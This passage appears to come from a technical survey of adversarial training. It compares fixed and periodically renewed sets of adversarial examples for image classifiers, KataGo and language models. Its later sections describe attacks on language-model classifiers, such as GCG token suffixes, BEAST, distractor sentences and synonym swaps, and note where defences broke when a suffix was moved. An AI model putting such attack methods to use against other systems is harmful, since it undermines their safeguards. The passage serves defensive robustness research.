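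Yang and colleagues also found signs of limited data. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, a gap of 16.3 points, compared with 6.2 for ordinary training. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network with a coefficient of 3 from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% but slightly lowered its accuracy under attack, from 43.5% to 43.1%.

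Hou and colleagues suspect a lack of capacity instead. With their fine-tuning method, a ResNet-18 lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the much larger ResNet-101 gained 0.1. The ResNet-101 was also more robust, with 14.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 8.5% for the ResNet-18. But Yang and colleagues' network had enough capacity to fit almost all of its training images, both clean and attacked, so a larger network may help mainly because it generalises better.

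Wei and colleagues go further and argue that one set of weights cannot serve clean and adversarial images equally well. They observed that the average weights of convolutional filters cluster more tightly in robust networks than in ordinary ones. This shows that the two kinds of training produce different networks, but it does not rule out a single network that handles both kinds of image equally well. They add a second network that estimates whether an input is adversarial and adjusts the main network's weights to suit. A fair test has to attack both networks together, because an attacker could also try to make the second network set the wrong weights.

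### Overwriting what the source model knew

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, or mixing old training data with the new. The clean half of a paired batch already does this, so forgetting should be small in static training unless α is close to 1 or the learning rate is too high. Dynamic fine-tuning with α = 1 lacks this protection and depends on a careful learning-rate schedule.

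Fine-tuning the source model on clean images alone, with the same schedule and number of updates, can show how much of the drop in clean accuracy comes from the fine-tuning itself. If clean accuracy falls in this control run too, the schedule contributes to the drop. If it falls only when adversarial examples are included, the developer can compare accuracy on clean training images with accuracy on clean test images. A large gap suggests too little data. Low accuracy on both suggests that the network lacks capacity or has lost fragile features, and a run with a larger network can help to tell these apart.

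### What a small loss is worth

Static training often lowers clean accuracy only slightly, but a small drop does not show how much robustness the model gained in return. The statically trained census network collapsed under attack, and the source model, which has lost no clean accuracy, has no robustness.

To show the trade-off, the developer fine-tunes one network for each value of α, including 0, and plots each with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and re-attack accuracy on the vertical axis. The developer has to run the same attack with the same budget against every network. The developer can then remove any point that is lower than another on both axes and join the rest with straight lines.

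An operator who has two networks, A and B, can reach every point on the straight line between them by choosing at random for each input, using A with probability q and B otherwise. Expected clean accuracy is then exactly q times A's plus (1 − q) times B's. Expected accuracy under attack is at least the same weighted average of the two robust accuracies, because a single perturbed image can do no more damage to each network than that network's own worst case. For a new training method to be worth using, its results have to lie above that line.

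Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with fresh PGD examples, at α = 0.5 and α = 1. Each pair below is clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

| Budget in training and testing | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% / 1.0% | 90.1% / 69.1% | 89.6% / 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% / 0.1% | 88.3% / 55.6% | 86.5% / 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% / 0.0% | 84.7% / 37.6% | 79.6% / 41.9% |

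Raising α from 0 to 0.5 gains about 5 points of robustness at 8/255 for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 gains less than one. The network at α = 0.5 is also well above the straight line between the other two, which reaches only 24.8% robustness at a clean accuracy of 84.7%.

The static network in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* fails the same test. It had 87.2% clean accuracy and 11.4% under white-box PGD, compared with 91.6% and 1.3% for the undefended classifier and 75.3% and 41.2% for the PGD-trained one. Static training lost 4.4 points of clean accuracy, while PGD training lost 16.3. But using the PGD-trained network for a random 27% of inputs and the undefended one for the rest would also give 87.2% on clean images, with slightly higher accuracy under attack, at least 12.1%.

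To compare two methods, the developer picks a clean accuracy that both curves reach and compares their re-attack accuracies there. Yang and colleagues give suitable points for CIFAR-10. A network trained on the sum of the clean and adversarial losses, which amounts to α = 0.5, had 84.6% clean accuracy and 40.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD. TRADES with a coefficient of 6 had 84.5% and 48.6%, so it was 7.7 points more accurate under this attack at nearly the same clean accuracy. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy under attack has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the difference is not due to the choice of test images. A stronger attack might change it, however.

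If one curve ends before it reaches the other's clean accuracy, the two can't be compared at that level, and extending the curve by guesswork would be a mistake. A static curve may also never reach the re-attack accuracy the developer needs.

### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

Some kinds of adversarial training improve clean accuracy, most clearly when they use changes that a good classifier should ignore. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of their width. Using the most damaging of ten random transformations each time raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, while picking one at random raised it to 95.1%. The adversarial choice therefore gave no extra clean accuracy, but accuracy on the worst rotations was 73.9%, compared with 67.7% for the random choice. Robust self-training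 raised clean accuracy to 95.8% with either choice.

Clean accuracy is also more likely to rise when the budget or the dataset is small. On the full MNIST dataset, Tsipras and colleagues measured 99.31% clean accuracy for ordinary training and 99.43% for training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images at a budget of 0.1. The difference is 12 of the 10,000 test images and may be due to chance. At a budget of 0.3, training on adversarial images alone lowered clean accuracy to 97.37%. Raghunathan and colleagues found that robust self-training with PGD at a small ℓ∞ budget beat ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 images at every training-set size they tried, although it also used unlabelled images, which ordinary training did not.

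The gains from AdvProp depended on separate normalisation layers. The best evidence that stored examples can raise clean accuracy is the poisoning experiment of Fowl and colleagues, in which adding adversarial images to a small clean set raised it by about 3 points. Those images added pictures that the clean set lacked. In ordinary static training, every adversarial image is an altered copy of a clean one already in the set, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

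### The gap in recent benchmarks

The measured loss in clean accuracy depends on the baseline. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, and compares their clean accuracy with the median of published models, the median of the ten best, and the accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. The same-architecture comparison gives the fairest estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, though the two models may still have been trained on different amounts of data.

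*Auto-ART* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 entries from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard, all at a budget of 8/255. A WideResNet-28-10 reaches 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 63.9% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is about 1.5 points below the 95.2% that Raghunathan and colleagues measured for an ordinary network of the same architecture. Their PGD-trained version, without extra data, was 7.9 points below the ordinary network. A larger WideResNet-70-16 on the list is more robust, at 66.1%, but has only 88.7% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a WideResNet-94-16 first on the leaderboard, so neither of these two models is the most robust.

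On ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a robust ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with 198 million parameters, reaches 78.8% accuracy on clean images and 60.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255. A large EfficientNet that Xie and colleagues trained for clean accuracy in 2019 reached 85.2%, about 6 points more. The architectures differ, so this gap is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost to robust training. On both datasets, attacks still cause far more errors than robust training adds on clean images.

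### Robust Alignment

In *Robust Alignment* (April 2026), Wang, Ye and colleagues try to recover clean accuracy by using weaker perturbations on some training images. They define boundary samples as images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255 instead of 8/255 on CIFAR-10). When they trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and varied the perturbation on these images alone, clean accuracy changed but final robustness hardly did. Weakening the perturbations on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

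Their method therefore gives boundary samples a smaller, fixed perturbation. It also adds a second loss term, which works as follows.

1. Make two versions of a training image with ordinary augmentation, such as cropping or flipping.
2. Attack each version separately.
3. Blend the two adversarial images, pixel by pixel, in proportions λ and 1 − λ.
4. Train the network so that its prediction on the blend matches the same blend of its predictions on the two versions before the attack.

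If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one version and 0.7 on the other, and λ is 0.5, the target for the blended adversarial image is 0.8. This is meant to make the network's response change gradually across the budget, so that the boundary between classes becomes simpler. The method makes all its attacks during training, so it is dynamic.

Wang and colleagues report averages over three runs. Each pair is clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

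| Dataset and network | PGD training | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.3% / 17.1% | 46.8% / 17.9% |

Neither number falls in any row, but most gains are about a point or less. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Robust Alignment and an older method, Cons-AT, both have 58.5% accuracy on clean images. Under AutoAttack, Robust Alignment has 25.7% and Cons-AT 25.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, Wang and colleagues built their method on ReBAT, a stronger recent method, and clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.8% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%.

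They also rank methods by the arithmetic mean of clean and robust accuracy, which can mislead. On CIFAR-100, a network with 80% clean accuracy and no robustness would score 40, higher than three of the nine earlier methods in one of their comparisons. Its harmonic mean, the other score they use, would be zero.

Other recent work also reports progress on both clean and robust accuracy. *S2O* (2026), which adds second-order statistics of the weights to adversarial training, improved clean and AutoAttack accuracy for two vision transformers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) eases the trade-off by requiring the model to be correct on most perturbations instead of all of them. This suits random disturbances better than attacks, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works.

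A developer could use Robust Alignment's smaller perturbations in a fixed set, but would need to change the definition of a boundary sample. The ordinary ResNet tested by Tsipras and colleagues had only 1.0% accuracy at a budget of 2/255, so even 0.8/255 would probably change the source model's answer on a large share of the images. Shrinking the perturbations on all of those images would make the training set much weaker.

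## Renewing the adversarial set in rounds

A developer can fine-tune on a stored set for a few epochs, attack the current network, store the new examples and continue, rather than attack the network at every step. With R attacks of K steps each and E epochs on paired batches, this takes RK + 2E gradient passes per input. For ten epochs with ten-step PGD, one attack gives a total of 30 passes, five attacks give 70, and an attack in every epoch gives 120, the same number as dynamic training.

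The developer also has to decide whether to keep the old examples. In the worked example, a linear classifier that trained only on the latest set alternated forever between two sets of weights. Keeping every old example guards against such cycles but makes each epoch longer. Running five attacks two epochs apart would then take 90 passes instead of 70.

### Retraining until no attack is new

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) turns this into an algorithm called RAD, for "retraining with adversarial examples". Li and colleagues have spam filters in mind, so only the malicious inputs come from an attacker.

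1. Train a classifier on the original data plus all stored adversarial examples. In the first round there are none.
2. Attack the new classifier once for each malicious training example. If no change would benefit the attacker, the attack returns the example as it was.
3. Add every result that is not already in the training data, with the label "malicious".
4. Repeat from step 1 until an attack produces nothing new.

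Li and colleagues tested RAD on Enron e-mails and MNIST digits, using logistic regression, a support vector machine (a classifier trained with the hinge loss) and a small neural network. RAD stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. Accuracy under attack hardly depended on how much the attacker was willing to change, and clean accuracy was never significantly worse than without retraining. On a version of the e-mail data with only 30 yes-or-no features, RAD did nearly as well as an earlier algorithm that directly minimises the loss under attack but cannot handle many more features.

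In most of these tests, the attacker behaved as assumed in training. The retrained filters also remained effective when the attacker used a different penalty for changes. This is better evidence of robustness, though the attacker still followed the same general strategy.

### Why stopping gives a bound

Let θ be RAD's classifier when it stops. Let S(θ) be its training loss, summed over the original data and all stored examples. Let A(θ) be its adversarial loss, computed by replacing each malicious example with the version the attacker would choose against θ. If there is a penalty on large weights, both sums include it.

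1. The last attack found nothing new, so the attacker's choice for each malicious example is already in the training data. Every term of A(θ) therefore also appears in S(θ).
2. The other terms of S(θ) are losses, which cannot be negative. So A(θ) ≤ S(θ).
3. Let A* be the lowest adversarial loss that any classifier of this type could reach. By definition, A* ≤ A(θ), and so A* ≤ S(θ).

Li and colleagues state the last inequality, that the training loss is an upper bound on the optimal adversarial loss. The second step is more useful to a developer because it applies to the classifier they have trained. Suppose the cross-entropy losses of a two-class filter sum to 3 when RAD stops. Each misclassified input contributes at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so the attack can fool the filter on at most four training examples.

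This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas the training loss in static training with α = 1 is only a lower bound. The upper bound still covers only the training inputs, and Yang and colleagues found that a network can be far less robust on test images.

The proof holds only if RAD stops. RAD must stop eventually if each input has finitely many possible versions, but images have too many for that guarantee to be of practical use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings of each, so an image can have up to 17³⁰⁷² versions. PGD from a random starting point will almost never return the same one twice. A developer could stop when new attacks rarely succeed, but would then be relying on measured re-attack accuracy rather than the proof.

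For the bound to hold, RAD's attack must also be as good as the real attacker's. Finding the best attack is intractable for many models, and an attacker who searches better than RAD may find an example outside the stored data. Li and colleagues extend the bound to attacks that have a known probability of missing the best change. With 1,000 malicious examples and a 1% chance of failure on each, their formula adds about 19 errors to the bound at 95% confidence. More random restarts reduce the chance of failure, but nobody knows exactly what that chance is for PGD on a deep network.

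### What the bound means for a tuned weight

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the developer does not remove or reweight the stored examples. Li and colleagues note that restoring the original balance between malicious and benign data loses the guarantee. It would not cover the pool that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, because they kept replacing part of it.

In RAD, the number of stored versions of an input therefore determines the adversarial weight α. With k versions, α is k/(k + 1), which rises from 0.5 with one version to 0.95 with 19.

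Lowering α to protect clean accuracy weakens the bound that training gives on the loss under attack. Suppose every input has k stored versions, and the final attack always returns one of them. That version has a weight of only α/k in the average training loss, so the average loss under attack is at most k/α times the training loss. With five stored versions, this factor is 6 at RAD's weight of 5/6 and 10 at α = 0.5.

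A classifier can still be robust without the guarantee, as the three-feature classifier from the worked example shows. With a single fixed set, its re-attack accuracy was at most about 5% at any α. The table shows its results when the developer applies RAD and gives equal weight to the clean data and each stored set.

| Round | Sets in the training data | Signs of the three weights | Clean accuracy | Re-attack accuracy |
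|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | +, +, + | 99.95% | 0.2% |
| 2 | Clean and one stored set | +, +, − | 93.8% | below 0.1% |
| 3 | Clean and two stored sets | +, −, + | 72.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | Clean and three stored sets | +, +, + | 93.9% | 48.9% |

In round 4 the signs are the same as in round 1, so the attack returns examples that are already in the data, and RAD stops. Training in rounds has raised re-attack accuracy roughly tenfold over the best single set, but a classifier using only feature 1 would reach 69.1%. The bound holds, but it is weak because the training loss is high.

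If the developer instead holds α at 0.5 and splits the remaining weight equally among the stored sets, the procedure stops a round earlier, with 52.1% re-attack accuracy and 87.2% clean accuracy. This reweighting removes the guarantee but slightly improves robustness. A developer who tunes α in a scheme with rounds should judge the result with fresh attacks, as in static training.

### How fast a stored set goes stale

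The right interval between attacks depends on how long old examples keep working. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, using dynamic training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They saved the network after each of three consecutive epochs, attacked these versions, and tried the examples on the network from the following epoch. The examples kept more than 93% of their effect, measured by either errors or loss. Examples from networks trained in the same way with different random seeds transferred less well.

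The training method ATTA saves each image's perturbation and uses it as the starting point for the next epoch's attack, so one gradient step per epoch gradually builds a strong attack. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of single steps raised the loss as much as 12 PGD steps from the clean image. On MNIST, 40 epochs of single steps matched 35 PGD steps.

Random cropping and flipping make perturbations harder to reuse, because a perturbation computed for one crop does not line up with the next. ATTA maps each perturbation back to the uncropped image before saving it. Without this step, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 51.0% to 42.6%. A developer with a fixed set can avoid the same misalignment by cropping the clean image and its perturbation together.

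The table compares ATTA with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD test.

| Training | Attack steps per epoch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 93.2% | 22.3% | 435 minutes |
| PGD | 10 | 87.5% | 47.1% | 2,027 minutes |
| ATTA | 1 | 85.7% | 51.0% | 134 minutes |
| ATTA | 10 | 83.8% | 54.3% | 690 minutes |

One-step ATTA took about one-fifteenth as long as ten-step PGD training. Reusing adversarial examples cannot explain the whole difference, because one-step PGD training computes as many attack gradients per epoch as one-step ATTA but took three times as long. Zheng and colleagues trained ATTA for only 40 epochs, and this shorter schedule probably accounts for the rest. The strongest attack they reported on the CIFAR-10 networks, 100-step PGD, lowered ten-step ATTA's accuracy to 52.6%. AutoAttack might lower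 it further.

Zheng and colleagues found that the network changes so much early in training that perturbations from those epochs tend to be useless later, so on CIFAR-10 they discarded all saved perturbations every ten epochs. They never needed to do this on MNIST. How long saved perturbations stay useful evidently depends on how far the parameters move rather than on the number of epochs itself.

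A static set probably becomes outdated faster than one would expect from the 93% figure, because ATTA keeps updating its perturbations, whereas static training keeps lowering the loss on the same examples. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate may partly offset this, since it changes the parameters less than training from scratch. To check whether the set is outdated, a developer can attack the current network on a few hundred validation inputs and compare the loss on these new examples with the loss on the stored adversarial versions of the same inputs. If the new examples cause a much higher loss, the set needs renewing.

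*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* describes a 120-epoch run on CIFAR-10 in which using the weaker FGSM attack instead of PGD for the first 20 epochs produced a more robust network than using PGD throughout. If there is only enough compute for a few strong attacks, it is probably better to use them in the later epochs.

### Rounds with generated inputs

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, ran many rounds against an attack with no perturbation budget. The attack generates new images rather than altering existing ones. It takes a generator network trained to draw digits of a requested class and fine-tunes it to draw digits that the classifier gets wrong. For example, the attack succeeds if the requested digit is 3 and the generated image looks like a 3, but the classifier labels it 5.

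In each round, they fine-tuned the original generator against the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the training data, and trained the classifier until it classified almost all of the data correctly. In the first few rounds, a newly tuned generator fooled the classifier with more than 80% of its images, and this still happened after 30 rounds. By then the added images would have totaled 2.4 million, compared with 60,000 in the MNIST training set.

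The classifier may have learned to resist each earlier generator, but RAD never came close to meeting its stopping condition. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a generator without a budget is unlikely to run out of new kinds of image.

Some of the successes may be false, because each generated image is labeled with the class the generator was meant to draw, whether or not the image shows it. In a separate test against a different classifier, human judges agreed with that class for about 80% of the images. If the error rate was similar here, the classifier also trained on many wrong labels. The result provides little evidence about attacks within a small ε, where the attacker has far fewer possible images to choose from.

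### Fixed positions and repeated rounds in Go

The board game Go offers a test in which the attacker can make only legal moves. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented a weak program that beats it with a "cyclic" attack. The program gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo then fails to defend from capture. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without computer help.

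In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two defences, one roughly like training on a fixed set and the other roughly like training in rounds. For the first, KataGo's developer had written a collection of positions that contain the attack. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play training games, at first 0.08%, started from these positions. The starting positions were fixed, but the current network played out each game, so the training was less static than fine-tuning on stored images.

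For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Its training data still included games from all earlier rounds.

Both defences worked against the attacks used in training. The version trained on fixed positions never lost to the original adversary. The version trained in rounds beat nearly every earlier adversary almost every time, given a moderate amount of search. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended version. In the table, "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits.

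| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions, December 2023 | Non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Fixed positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Fixed positions with later additions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, continued from the ninth round's adversary training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
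| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

The third row is a small example of renewal. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks in the first two rows. Tseng and colleagues then found another cyclic attack that won more than half its games.

Rounds may have given somewhat better protection at high levels of search, but we can't tell from the table, because the defended networks had different training histories and each faced adversaries with different amounts of training. The separately trained attacker in the last two rows needed less than 5% of the compute used for the defended network to reach its 81%. More training did not make it effective at 4,096 visits.

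People see little difference between the cyclic attacks and can defend against all of them in much the same way. KataGo seems to have learned the particular shapes in its training games rather than a general rule that would protect it. The deepfake detectors that resisted PGD images but not FGSM ones failed similarly, but KataGo's failure is a worse sign because it had trained on several variations of the same attack over nine rounds.

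Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, so renewing a set more often, or with more varied attacks, would require a way to find them with less compute. Some developers of language models also alternate rounds of attack and training.

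### A fixed dataset from a robust network

The failures so far come from what a fixed set contains, and a different kind may do better. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built a dataset for CIFAR-10. Ordinary training on it, without any attacks, produced a partly robust network.

1. Train a network dynamically, so that it relies mostly on features an attacker cannot easily change.
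2. For each training image x, pick a second training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Adjust the pixels of the second image until the robust network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it responds to x. This takes 1,000 gradient steps.
4. Store the adjusted image with the label of x.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way.

The robust network's features match those of x, so they predict the label. The remaining features come mostly from a random image, so they should carry no information about the label.

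A set of attacks on an ordinary network reverses the fragile features, as in the poisoning experiment of Fowl and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues' dataset instead aims to make those features useless in either direction. The dataset resembles the equilibrium attack in the worked example, except that the developer does not have to know which features are fragile, because that information comes from the robust network.

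Ilyas and colleagues measured the attacker's change by its Euclidean length, so the budgets in this table are not comparable with the ℓ∞ budgets used elsewhere.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Dynamic | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
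| Ordinary, on a robust dataset made from random noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Ordinary, on a dataset made with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

In the control (last row), the same procedure with an ordinary network in step 1 gave almost no robustness, so the benefit comes from the robust network and not from blending images. The new network can have a different architecture from the robust network.

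The dataset cannot replace dynamic training, because building it requires a dynamically trained network, which is much more robust than the network trained on the dataset. Part of this gap in robustness is due to ordinary overfitting. At a budget of 0.25, the network trained on the dataset had an accuracy under attack of 77.3% on its training images, 62.5% on unseen images adjusted in the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images.

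Later work casts doubt on even this partial robustness. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) found in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* that networks trained on the robust dataset have input gradients close to zero. This is a form of gradient masking, and attacks that avoid it succeeded once the budget was large enough. Ilyas and colleagues had run up to 2,500 steps of PGD and tried the Carlini–Wagner loss, but both depend on gradients.

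Tsilivis and colleagues ran into the same problem with a dataset they built. They used kernel regression, where a formula gives the trained model's predictions directly from its training data. This let them attack the model and then adjust the training images to lower the loss under attack. With 5,000 adjusted MNIST images, one model reached 96.3% clean accuracy and 76.6% under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. But models trained on such datasets had vanishing gradients, and they failed against attacks designed to work despite that.

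In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) likewise found only limited robustness when they tested a classifier trained on the robust dataset with AutoAttack under an ℓ∞ budget. By contrast, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) again reports non-trivial accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs after ordinary training on the robust dataset.

These findings are compatible if the dataset gives some protection against small changes and little against larger ones. If so, the 48% is best read as an upper bound on robustness at a small Euclidean budget. The experiment still shows that a fixed dataset can change which features a network learns, but it is weak evidence that any fixed dataset can match training against fresh attacks.

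## Fixed and renewed attack sets for language models

An attacker can follow the gradient to change an image's pixels slightly, but cannot adjust text this way because it is made of discrete tokens (words or parts of words). A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along this gradient usually ends at a point that matches no token, so the attacker has to search through possible substitutions and run the model on many of them.

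These searches are slow, so the obvious alternative to repeating them during training is to store a set of examples. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked a film review classifier with a genetic algorithm that took an average of 43.5 seconds per successful attack on one GPU. At that rate, attacking all 25,000 training reviews once would take over 12 days, and attacking them again in each of ten epochs would take about four months. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, concluded that making new examples at every iteration is feasible for images but not where only slow attacks exist.

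Text also has no natural perturbation budget, since changing one word can change the correct answer. Alzantot and colleagues let their attack replace at most 20% of the words in a review, using only near-synonyms. Twenty volunteers then labeled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original label.

### Early experiments with stored text

Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Their attack adds a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. It lowered the average F1 score of 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures how well the words of the model's answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

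The full attack includes editing by paid workers, which would have cost too much for the whole training set, so Jia and Liang stored one unedited distracting sentence for each training question. They trained a model called BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered paragraphs together, which made α about 0.5. They tested it on the original attack and on a variant that used different false answers and put the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end.

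| Test data | F1, ordinary training | F1, training with stored distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractors of the stored kind | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Altered distractors | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model failed because it had learned a shortcut, much as image classifiers do when labels leak. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. Jia and Liang changed the sentence's position and the false answers together, so the result does not show which mattered more. The stored sentences could not become outdated as the network changed, because fixed rules generated them without a source model.

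Alzantot and colleagues had even less success. Their attack changed the classifier's answer on 97% of the reviews they tried. They added 1,000 stored adversarial reviews to the training set and trained a new classifier from scratch. It classified nearly 100% of the stored reviews correctly but was no more robust on test reviews.

That near-perfect score is accuracy on training examples, so it shows only that the classifier memorised them. The stored reviews also made up 4% of the training data, below the smallest share Thakur and colleagues tried on images (15%). The experiment, which Alzantot and colleagues call preliminary, therefore cannot show whether a larger set would have helped.

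The attack used to generate the training examples can also matter. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020), training on stored examples from the genetic attack gave no defence against the paper's own attack, which produces more fluent sentences. Training on the fluent examples made the genetic attack succeed less often. Adding 250 of them also raised clean accuracy on a sentence-comparison task, with larger gains when there was less training data.

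In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), the researchers fine-tuned already trained classifiers on new adversarial examples in every epoch. The attack's success rate gradually fell, but so did clean accuracy on film reviews.

### A growing pool of attacks

Researchers at FAR.AI studied renewing the attack set in rounds on a much larger scale. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then repeatedly attacked and retrained them. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to search for a short string of tokens to append to the input.

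In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, the study's first version from July 2024, Howe, Zajac and colleagues started with 2,000 clean examples and added 200 adversarial ones after each round. They kept all the old examples, so the adversarial share of the training data grew steadily. If every example counts equally, α reaches 0.5 in round 11 and about 0.74 in round 30.

The later version controls the mixture more closely. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used the following procedure.

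1. Attack 200 randomly chosen training examples, using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Build a training set of 1,000 examples. Take up to 800 from the pool and the rest from 20,000 clean examples.
3. Train on this set, save the model, and return to step 1 with a slightly stronger attack.

The adversarial weight is therefore 0.2 in the first round, 0.4 in the second, 0.6 in the third and 0.8 from then on. Once the pool holds more than 800 examples, the procedure favours recent examples and those on which the model has a high loss. It ranks the pool by recency and by loss, then averages the two ranks. An example is half as likely to be drawn as one about 140 places above it in the combined ranking. Because the sampling is uneven, RAD's upper bound on the adversarial loss does not apply.

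The attack has to get stronger because its early version finds almost no new examples against later models. The number of GCG search steps therefore rises from 8 to 64.

On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The rates after training were measured by attacking the trained models again. The models also resisted GCG with 128 steps and BEAST, another attack that appends tokens. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, even with α at 0.8, possibly because clean text rarely ends in a string of unrelated tokens, so a model can learn to handle such strings without changing how it processes ordinary text.

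However, the protection depended on where the attacker put the string. Training used strings at the end of the input. When the attacker moved the string to 90% of the way through the input, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, no model was reliably robust. Renewing the examples did not prevent a failure similar to the one Jia and Liang found with a fixed set.

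### What model size changes

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model (7.6 million parameters) and less than 20% of the time against the largest (about 12 billion), but on spam it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports mixed results for three reward models, which score the quality of a chat model's answers. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

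Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each round used more. In the later version of the study, large models that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

The two versions report different results for models trained on a weak attack, which appends random tokens, and tested with GCG. In the first version, models with over 100 million parameters benefited most, and GCG's success rate against them fell below 25% within four rounds. In the later version, small models benefited most, and even for them the rate fell only from above 95% to just below 75%. The first version tested with only ten steps of GCG, while the later one used 128 in its plots of the early rounds, which may explain part of the difference. Given these conflicting results, developers can't rely on model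 size to make up for a weak training attack.

Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they studied, doubling the compute used for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. Larger models were harder to attack for a given share of their original training compute, so the researchers suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage. They are extrapolating from classifiers and one main attack, and the chat models they tested had no adversarial training beyond what their developers had done.

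### From clean accuracy to helpful answers

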